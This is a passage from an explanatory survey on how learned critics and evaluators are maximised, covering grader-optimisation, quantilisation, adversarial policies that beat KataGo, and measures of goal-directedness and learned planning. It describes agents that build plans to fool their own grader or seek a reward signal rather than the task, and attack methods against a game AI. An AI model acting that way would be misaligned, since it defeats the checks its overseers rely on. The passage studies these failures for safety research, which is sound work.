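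Some designs choose among the policy's own proposals, much as EMaQ does, so the critic can only pick an action that the policy might have taken anyway. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), the policy proposes several movements and a video model predicts the final camera image after each. A vision-language model then compares the predicted images and picks a movement. *V-VLAPS* (2026) adds a learned value function to a tree search in which a fixed robot policy proposes the actions.

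Other designs let the critic change the movement itself. In *Guided Action Flow*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a policy that refines random noise into a short sequence of movements over ten steps. At each step, their method nudges the movements in the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest, up to a capped size. This is the same gradient that DDPG's actor follows, but here it changes only the movements being generated, not the policy's parameters. They trained a separate critic for each task, using IQL on 40 attempts by the same unchanged policy, including failures.

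On six tasks with a real robot arm, such as putting a stapler in a box, the success rate rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. With altered lighting or a distracting object, it rose from 34.2% to 49.2% on the three tasks tested. Nudges of the same size in random directions lowered success by 13.3 percentage points, so the gain came from what the critic had learned.

Using a critic that lacked some of the policy's inputs was worse than using no critic. On two of the tasks, the full critic raised success by 20 points, but a critic without the camera images lowered it by 21.3 points, and one without the positions of the robot's joints and gripper lowered it by 17.5. The policy itself still received all of these inputs in both cases.

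*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) reports a similar benefit. It trains a component to supply the critic's guidance using less computation, and this improved every policy tested, in three simulated benchmarks and on a real robot.

These results come from gentle maximisation. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the critic typically moved an action by only 3% to 5% of the usual distance between two of the policy's own samples. Because the critic had also been trained on that policy's attempts, it was scoring actions very similar to those in its training data. Yang and colleagues measured how much further a stronger setting would move the actions, but only on recorded observations, without running the robot, so their results don't show how far the critic could move actions before success began to fall.

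## When do value errors become targets rather than noise?

Yang and colleagues' robot critic could change an action only slightly, which limited how far its errors could shift the robot's behaviour. A search that can change any part of a plan has no such limit, and it can use an evaluator's scores to build a plan that the evaluator misjudges. The formulas for the optimiser's curse don't cover this case, because they assume a fixed set of options, each with an error that arose by chance.

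### Finding errors and building them

Suppose every plan open to an agent has 1,000 yes-or-no details that don't affect how good the plan is. A learned grader, a function that scores plans, nevertheless adds a point for one setting of each detail and subtracts a point for the other. In a random plan these errors mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32 points.

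An agent that grades three random plans and picks the one with the highest grade overrates it by 27 points on average. With 1,000 random plans, the average overestimate rises to about 102 points. These are the overestimates expected from random errors, $0.85\sigma$ and $3.24\sigma$ respectively.

The grader may also make a systematic error. In this example, one plan in a hundred contains a certain phrase, and the grader always gives such plans 200 points too many. A sample of three plans includes the phrase only 3% of the time, so the error rarely matters. A sample of 1,000 includes about ten such plans, and one of them almost always wins, overrated by about 250 points. Grading the winner again doesn't help, because the grader adds the same 200 points. Using one grader to choose and another to value the choice, as in double Q-learning, also fails if both learned from the same data to overrate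 the phrase.

In the final case, the phrase is removed and the agent builds its own plan. It starts with a random plan, changes one detail at a time and keeps each change that raises the grade. After 1,001 gradings, every detail has the setting that gets the better grade.

| How the agent finds its plan | Plans graded | Average overestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three random plans | 3 | 27 |
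| Best of 1,000 random plans | 1,000 | 102 |
| Best of 1,000, when 1% contain an overrated phrase | 1,000 | about 250 |
| Changing one detail at a time | 1,001 | 1,000 |

The last figure is almost 32 standard deviations. An agent sampling at random would need around $2^{1000}$ plans to find the same one. The formula for random errors gives the wrong answer here because the search used each grade to choose the next plan, so the 1,001 plans were far from independent.

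Changing a plan one detail at a time works only because the errors follow a pattern. A given setting adds its point to the estimated value whatever the rest of the plan looks like. If similar plans had unrelated errors, changing one detail would be no better than drawing a new plan at random. Neural networks generalise by treating similar inputs alike, so their errors usually follow patterns too.

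Shrinkage doesn't solve the problem either, because the constructed plan still ranks first if all the estimates are equally noisy. A more sceptical agent might distrust any score 32 standard deviations above the mean, but a search could then build a plan that scores just below the cut-off.

### Aiming at the grade

The AI researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue that some proposals for safe AI would set up this kind of search on purpose. In these proposals, an actor suggests plans and a grader scores them, for example by predicting how many diamonds each plan would produce. The developers try to train an actor whose goal is the highest possible score. Turner calls this grader-optimisation, meaning that an agent's main or only aim is to get a high output from the evaluation procedure.

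If the training succeeds completely, the actor cares about scores and has no separate interest in diamonds. It prefers a plan that makes no diamonds to one that makes many if the first gets a higher score. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length: ten available actions at each of 20 steps give $10^{20}$ plans. Turner and Baker think that a set this large will contain plans that fool any grader people are likely to build, and that a more capable actor will be better at finding them. An argmax over all plans compares every plan by definition, so it needs no skill at finding them and suffers from the optimiser's curse at full strength.

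In one illustration, a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about working hard (the "value-child") or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard (the "evaluation-child"). At first the two act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her opinion of any plan that involves him. The evaluation-child notices this and starts spending time near the teacher. Once he is much smarter than his mother, he looks for arguments or strange sequences of symbols that would get an enormous rating from his model of her. The value-child has no reason to look for these, since they wouldn't involve any hard work.

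The argument is narrower than it may sound:

- It concerns how a trained agent makes decisions. Developers can use a grader to reward an agent during training without producing an agent that aims at the grader's output. (Whether reward is what trained agents pursue is a separate dispute.)
- The agent doesn't need to tamper with anything. The grader can be a mathematical function inside the agent's own planning, and the plans that fool it can be ordinary sequences of actions.
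- Comparing options isn't enough to make an agent a grader-optimiser. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but what they want is to have fun.
- The problem should be mild when an agent has only a few simple actions, and it disappears if the grader approves only a short list of plans that people have already checked.

By these standards, a greedy Q-learning agent on Atari isn't much of a grader-optimiser. It chooses the highest of at most 18 action values and can't construct new options. An actor trained through a critic, as in DDPG, is a less clear case, because training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate, but the finished actor just outputs an action.

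Turner and Baker doubt that judging a plan is easier than inventing one when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to deceive it. One obvious repair, making the grader more capable whenever the actor becomes more capable, relies on judging being easier. They also don't expect simple goals to be much safer, since a grader for picking flowers can be fooled too. Turner has estimated about a 95% chance that people will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent.

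In a follow-up, Turner describes how an agent could plan without aiming for high evaluations. The value-child finds his friends at school talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will distract him in maths class, and he wants to work hard, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He evaluates a plan in doing so, but his goal is to work hard rather than to find a highly rated plan. Turner also compares two people who love diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. Both would make diamonds if they had the power, despite their different goals, while an agent that wants high estimates of diamond production might make none.

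### Does caring about the right thing avoid the problem?

People seldom consider more than a few plans, which Turner takes as a sign that intelligent agents don't need to maximise over everything. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replies that a short list of plans isn't necessarily safe. If the plans are good, the process that produced them must have selected them from a vast number of worse ones, and one has to ask what it was selecting for. The plans might be safe because they resemble ones people have already tried, but eventually people will want an AI to come up with something new.

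The experiments with EMaQ support Shah on this point, since the results depended heavily on which model proposed the actions.

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, adds that humans are not a very reassuring example, because they consider few plans yet regularly talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. Dai argues that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas, and would fall for some of the same harmful ones. Turner replies that in most of these cases, other people shaped the ideas to win converts, but he accepts that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had assumed.

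Shah's main objection is that giving an agent the right values is difficult for the same reason that building a good grader is. Developers have to judge the agent's behaviour during training, and their mistakes shape what it learns. If they reward it for a photograph of diamonds because they think the diamonds are real, it may come to value photographs of diamonds. The mother might likewise end up with a child who values difficult work for its own sake, takes ever harder courses, and gets worse grades. The child isn't trying to fool anyone, but his mother still doesn't get what she wanted. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, similarly argued that the conflict between what the programmer means by "diamonds" and what the AI means remains, but a description of the AI alone leaves it out.

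Defenders of the distinction accept that both designs can go wrong in training. They argue that a grader-optimiser has a further problem afterwards, because it keeps searching for mistakes in its grader for as long as it runs, whereas an agent with slightly wrong values has no reason to make them worse. Shah thinks this further problem would be small for anyone who had solved the training problem. The grader also only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit it, and it could examine the actor's reasoning as well as the finished plan.

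This dispute is about which design would be easier to get right, and there is little evidence either way because nobody has built both and compared them. Both sides agree that a strong search will find errors in a grader that isn't robust to that search.

Shah also questions whether a grader-optimiser would want to exploit its grader. An agent that can reflect on its evaluations might worry that they are mistaken and try to improve them. An agent that can't has no standard by which its grader could be mistaken, so nothing has gone wrong from its point of view.

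Whether reflection helps depends on what exactly the agent wants. Suppose that the grader predicts the outcome $o$ of a plan $p$ and then scores the prediction:

$$G(p) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[U(o) \mid p\right]$$

The hat marks the agent's own prediction, which may be mistaken. An agent that wants the real outcome to have a high $U$ has good reason to check its predictions, especially when a plan looks too good to be true. An agent that wants $G(p)$ itself to be high has no such reason, and would use any insight into the prediction model to find plans that exploit the model's errors. One of Shah's critics drew this distinction and concluded that the first kind of agent shouldn't count as a grader-optimiser at all. That seems right, but it narrows the original claim, because many agents that use a grader would be of the first kind.

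The distinction makes no difference for a program that only computes $\arg\max_p G(p)$ and carries out the result. Such a program can't check its predictions, whatever goal its designers intended. How badly it goes wrong depends on how many plans it can reach and how accurately the grader scores them.

Wei Dai also worried that if an AI that maximises outperforms one that doesn't, a safe design that gives up maximising may lose out in competition. Turner thinks maximising is more likely to hurt performance, because an agent that maximises over everything wastes effort defending its evaluations against plans it didn't need to consider.

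### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser as a compromise between maximising a score and ignoring it. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some process that people trust, such as imitation of human behaviour. It ranks the plans by score and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction $q$ of the base probability. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability. If $q$ is 1, the quantiliser follows the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the plans that the base process could produce.

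A quantiliser never makes any plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. For any cost $c$ that can't be negative, including costs that the grader overlooks completely, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

Suppose the base process produces a disastrous plan one time in a million, and the grader rates that plan highest. An argmax picks it every time. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ picks it at most one time in 10,000. In the example with 1,000 details, the same quantiliser applied to random plans would overrate its choice by about 84 points on average, while the agent that builds its plan would overrate it by 1,000 points.

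Choosing the best of $N$ samples has a similar property, because it makes no plan more than $N$ times as likely. That helps explain why small values of $N$ worked well for EMaQ.

The same limit applies to good plans. If the base process would produce a brilliant plan once in a million draws, this quantiliser will produce it at most once in 10,000. The guarantee also covers only a single draw. If an agent quantilises each of ten steps separately, it can make a particular sequence of steps up to $1/q^{10}$ times as likely as under the base process.

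Turner and Baker object that everything depends on the base distribution, and that nobody has said what it should be. Drawing uniformly from all possible sequences of actions would be a poor choice, because nearly all of them achieve nothing, and the few that would produce a huge number of diamonds might do so by first building some other powerful and dangerous system. Imitating people is more promising, but the imitation has to be learned, and it may sometimes propose things that no person would do. A quantiliser makes those mistakes up to $1/q$ times as common if they score well. The inequality therefore replaces the problem of building a grader that nothing can fool with that of finding a base process that is very rarely disastrous. The second problem looks much easier for familiar tasks, but there may be no such process to imitate for tasks that nobody has done before.

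### A search for KataGo's mistakes

Turner and Baker assume that even a very good evaluator makes large mistakes that a thorough search can find. The best test of this assumption comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains and searches much the same way as AlphaZero.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It began with random parameters and played against weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones that searched more.

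The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass when the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. With a simple rule against passing too early, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same adversary.

Training against the corrected program produced a more serious attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary's training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

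More search helped KataGo, but not enough. Search is measured in visits, the number of positions KataGo evaluates before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, according to Wang and colleagues. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The network misjudges the ring in position after position, so the search averages the same mistake until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. Averaging over so many positions should have removed most of the network's mistakes about rings if they had been independent random errors.

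The adversary otherwise loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat virtually anyone.

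In ordinary play, by contrast, the best human player still needs a head start against KataGo. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. Afterwards he said he couldn't be confident of doing so consistently.

KataGo's value estimates are therefore excellent in the positions that normally arise and disastrously wrong in some that an opponent can bring about. This supports Turner and Baker's assumption about evaluators, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when an agent maximises its own evaluator. A separate program searched for KataGo's mistakes, and it was rewarded for winning real games, not for raising KataGo's estimates. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo's own search maximises over the same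 estimates on every move, and it hadn't made the problem obvious.

The adversary also found the weakness through long training, not through more search during a game. Giving it more than 600 visits per move didn't help and may have made it slightly worse. An agent would need similar training, or a comparable ability to experiment on its own evaluator, before it could construct such positions. But an agent might have better access to its own evaluator than the adversary had to KataGo, whose parameters were hidden from it.

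### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer win any of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it again won games, 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. In the games listed on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary either captures a huge group and wins by more than 50 points or loses by more than 100.

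Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence. They attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the result. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. New adversaries beat all three:

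| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | Ring attack by the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
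| Nine rounds of arms race | Ring attack by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, so the mistake wasn't due to missing information.

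The defences made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the arms race, the separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The final adversary did better at high visit counts, but training it took about a quarter as much computing power as training the defended program.

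The defended programs learned to beat the attacks they had seen, losing only a few per cent of games to them, but they didn't learn in general that a ring of stones can be captured. Tseng and colleagues found that small changes in a ring's shape or contents were enough to defeat a trained defence, although to a human player the changed rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend.

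The transformer was vulnerable too, so the convolutional design can't be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which both players use the same network. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the player that could capture it underrates its chances and rarely attacks, so training produces few games that would correct the error.

Training against many different opponents might therefore work better. Tseng and colleagues also suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less computing power, because in their arms race the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. Another option is a defence that keeps learning after release, so that an attacker can't practise against a fixed target.

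## Does explicit maximisation make an agent more goal-directed?

Whether explicit maximisation makes an agent more goal-directed depends on what "goal-directed" means, and researchers use the term in several ways. It seems natural to say that KataGo is trying to win, because it compares value estimates before every move, but a network that outputs moves directly can also win game after game without comparing any values.

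### Three meanings

Some researchers look only at behaviour and call an agent goal-directed if an observer can predict its actions well by assuming that it pursues some goal. Others look for planning, in which the agent represents possible outcomes and searches for actions that lead to good ones. A third test is whether the agent's behaviour changes at once, without retraining, when someone changes its objective.

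| Agent | Predictability | Planning | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Q-network | High if its values are accurate | None when it acts | Immediate for an edited Q-value, but not for a new reward |
| Policy network | High if training went well | None by design, though training may produce it | None, because it has no separate objective to edit |
| AlphaZero | High | Yes, through tree search | Immediate where the search reaches the end of the game |

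The greedy Q-network is the clearest case of responsiveness. In the earlier example, its values for actions A, B and C were 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5. If someone raises B's value to 2.1, the agent chooses B from then on. Raising B's logit in a policy network also makes B more likely, but this changes the behaviour directly rather than an objective behind it.

Murphy's column of three squares shows that an agent can respond like this without planning. The agent values moving down from the middle square at 0.9 and moving up at 0.73, so it heads for the bottom exit. If someone changes the 0.73 to 1, the agent immediately moves up instead. But in the top square it still values moving down at 0.81 and leaving by the top exit at 0, so it returns to the middle, moves up again and never leaves. A search using the rules of the environment would have shown that these moves never reach an exit.

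A greedy agent takes longer to respond to a new reward than an agent that searches. If the reward moved from the bottom exit to the top one, the greedy agent would keep going to the bottom until training had overwritten its old values. Q-learning, like any amortised method, computes these values in advance, so they still reflect the old reward. An agent that searched with the new reward would turn round on its next move.

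AlphaZero falls in between. If its programmers swapped the scores for winning and losing, the search would favour any loss it could reach, but the value network would still rate unfinished positions by the old scores. The programmers would have to reverse that network's output too. Even then, the policy network would direct the search towards strong moves first.

### A measure based on behaviour

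*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies predictability with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The measure builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it.

The calculation starts with a utility function $U$, which gives the value of each outcome. An agent could pursue $U$ with any degree of skill, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that some policy could achieve, and for each one they take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these are softmax policies:

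$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid s,a]\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature, so a large $\beta$ means a strong preference for the best action. The score for a policy $\pi$ with $n$ available actions is then

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

The measure is how much better the most accurate of these policies predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does. For a sequence of decisions, it adds up the terms and uses soft Q-values in place of immediate utilities.

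In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best predictor also chooses the cheese 80% of the time. It gives the mouse's actions an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese and a mouse that always avoids it both score 0.69, the maximum for two options, because the cheese's position predicts their behaviour equally well.

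Explicit maximisation makes behaviour much easier to predict from the critic, but it makes behaviour easy to predict from the real return only if the critic is accurate. Suppose A, B and C really are worth 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5. Under the formula, an agent that samples from a softmax of these values at temperature 1 scores 0.14, while a greedy agent, which always takes the highest-valued action, scores 1.10, the maximum possible with three actions. If the critic is wrong and the true values of A and B are swapped, the greedy agent still always takes A. Its score is still 1.10 if $U$ is the critic's estimate, but only 0.19 if $U$ is the true return.

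MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world, where the agent had to reach a goal without the wind blowing it onto a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero. In another test, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the best policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell as the goal grew, because success on an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for the goal. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the true one.

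MEG depends on an agent only through its policy, so it can't show how the agent chooses its actions. In the earlier table, a softmax over Q-values and a trained policy network gave the same probabilities as each other for A, B and C, so they would get the same score. A lookup table that reproduced all of AlphaZero's moves would also get the same score as AlphaZero.

The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function can refer to. If a policy's own actions count as outcomes, any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score, so there is little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first state, because that difference can lead them to spend their time in different states. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying an agent's internal workings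 could avoid these problems.

### Is reward what trained agents pursue?

An agent trained on rewards could be goal-directed without having reward as its goal. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is usually the case. The essay calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward to doing the task when it can't have both. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. This definition is based on behaviour, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

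In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it, because training has never strengthened computations that aim at the button.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't necessarily make them aim for reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly care about other things. Turner expects capable agents to care somewhat about reward, as some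 people do, but not to make it their main aim.

One exception in Turner's essay is value iteration, which repeatedly updates a value for every state and eventually produces an agent that seeks the largest reward available anywhere. If a drug on the other side of the world gave a huge reward, the agent would travel there to take it. Turner thinks this matters little for real agents, because they never explore everything. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with unlimited computing power, also maximises reward explicitly. In a 2023 note, Turner limits the essay's analysis to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

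Gwern, an independent writer on AI, objects that this leaves out the agents that matter most, because humans plan and advanced AI will too. In AlphaZero, for example, a large enough search would reach the end of every line of play, so errors in the value network would no longer matter. Gwern regards the network as a store of approximate search results and says the system as a whole optimises reward. Search programs for chess and Go will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, since only the result earns a reward. Gwern also thinks language models trained on text by humans, who plan, will optimise reward if they are capable enough and know enough about it.

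Turner agrees that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from explicitly searching for reward. But Turner says AlphaZero isn't such a system, because its search relies on a learned evaluation of unfinished positions. AlphaZero as a whole may be pursuing something that accompanied reward during training, such as winning or capturing pieces. One participant in the debate took the middle view that the search in AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, pursues plans that the value function rates highly. These ratings are learned from rewards but are not rewards themselves.

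Some of this disagreement is about wording. In chess, the reward is the result of the game, so "pursues reward" and "pursues winning" predict the same moves. Turner's pizza test can't distinguish these descriptions, because the program can't receive a reward of 1 without winning. The two sides also agree about explicit search for reward.

Gwern's argument and the middle view differ on how far search corrects a learned value function in practice. Gwern's argument describes the limit of a complete search, while the middle view implies that the value function's mistakes will keep affecting moves until the search reaches real results. KataGo's record fits the middle view better, since even very long searches often failed to correct its mistakes about rings of stones. A complete search of Go is infeasible, so we can infer little from the limit about any program that people can run.

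The other real disagreement is about agents that could get the reward signal without doing the task, and games such as chess can't settle it. An agent that plans with an accurate prediction of the signal should press the robot's button. An agent that plans with a value function trained only on collecting rubbish could badly overestimate or underestimate the value of pressing it. On Gwern's view, capable language models will seek the signal once they understand it. On Turner's, most won't unless training has already rewarded reasoning about reward.

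Human behaviour is also inconclusive. Many people say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them perfectly rewarding experiences for life, which suggests that reward isn't their main aim. One reply is that people do optimise reward, but badly, because the pain of abandoning their families outweighs the promised rewards when they imagine the choice.

### Planning in a policy trained without a model

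In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), an agent that plays Sokoban well, is a policy network that repeats its internal computation several times before each move. It has no explicit model of the game and doesn't choose moves by comparing value estimates.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside this network. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it did. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activations at one square of the board, to predict whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it,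 and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The network appeared to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels it first produced a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

To test whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They changed the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route pointed along that route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after changes of similar size taken from untrained probes.

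| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Same, untrained probes | Route of a box | Same, untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with untrained probes varied a lot between runs, but trained probes did much better in almost every comparison. When the researchers gave the network extra time by forcing it to stand still for five steps at the start, the routes they could read from its activations became more accurate. During training, extra time began to help the network solve more levels at about the point when the probes could read its routes well.

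*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another copy of DRC. Some of the network's channels (grids of activations matching the board) each represent one direction of movement. High activation at a square means the agent plans to push a box or move in that direction from there. The network's weights extend these activations one square at a time until they reach an obstacle. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along the path and remove it.

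When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored contents of the 59 path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The difference is only partly due to the number of channels, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

When two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one dominates. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as an approximate argmax, and they compare the activations to Q-values because the activations rate the available moves. A policy network without an explicit maximisation step had therefore learned something close to one. Someone who checked only whether the last step of an agent's code samples or takes a maximum would miss this.

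The learned values also differ from the training reward. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the path activations don't reflect length. The agent usually takes shorter paths because they tend to connect a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this tendency to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The result supports Turner's point that training can produce an objective that differs from the reward, though here the difference is small and the agent still tries to put boxes on targets.

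Planning may be unusually easy to learn in Sokoban, because what happens at a square depends only on its neighbours and DRC's layers have the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess policy

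Leela Chess Zero's policy network plays strong chess even without tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network looks ahead to future moves. The test used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. In each puzzle, the best line had at least three moves: Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move.

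The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced these, one square at a time, with activations from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right first move. The landing square of the *third* move was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one middle layer lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations of the most important unrelated square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

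They also found a component that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

These puzzles favour look-ahead, since Jenner and colleagues removed puzzles that a weaker network could solve. Their results concern one line of play, so they don't show that the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

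Look-ahead inside a policy doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would output if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output was a different one. They repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still working.

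The later layers tended to favour safe play, but 87.3% of these puzzles required a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues changed one layer's activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised the solution rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

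Leela's network also has a value output, which the policy output doesn't use. In 97.0% of the puzzles the policy failed, the value output estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the policy's move. Explicitly comparing those two values would therefore have corrected nearly all of these mistakes. However, the figure covers only puzzles the policy failed, so it doesn't show how often the value output is wrong elsewhere.

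A poor training objective can't explain the policy's mistakes. Leela's policy learns to imitate the search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. They suggest that the policy's preference for safe moves works well in ordinary games but carries over to rare positions where it doesn't. In these positions, explicit maximisation makes the move depend more on what the network has computed about winning. On Atari, choosing actions by the same kind of comparison made Rainbow perform worse because its values for unfamiliar states were unreliable.

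### Tests on language models

A language model might fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats only the second kind of failure as a lack of goal-directedness. It estimates a model's abilities from subtasks, then checks how fully the model uses them on a larger task. For example, a model that can measure accurately should take enough measurements to get a good estimate when the larger task depends on one. Most of the models tested performed worse than their abilities would have allowed.

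In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a particular layout.

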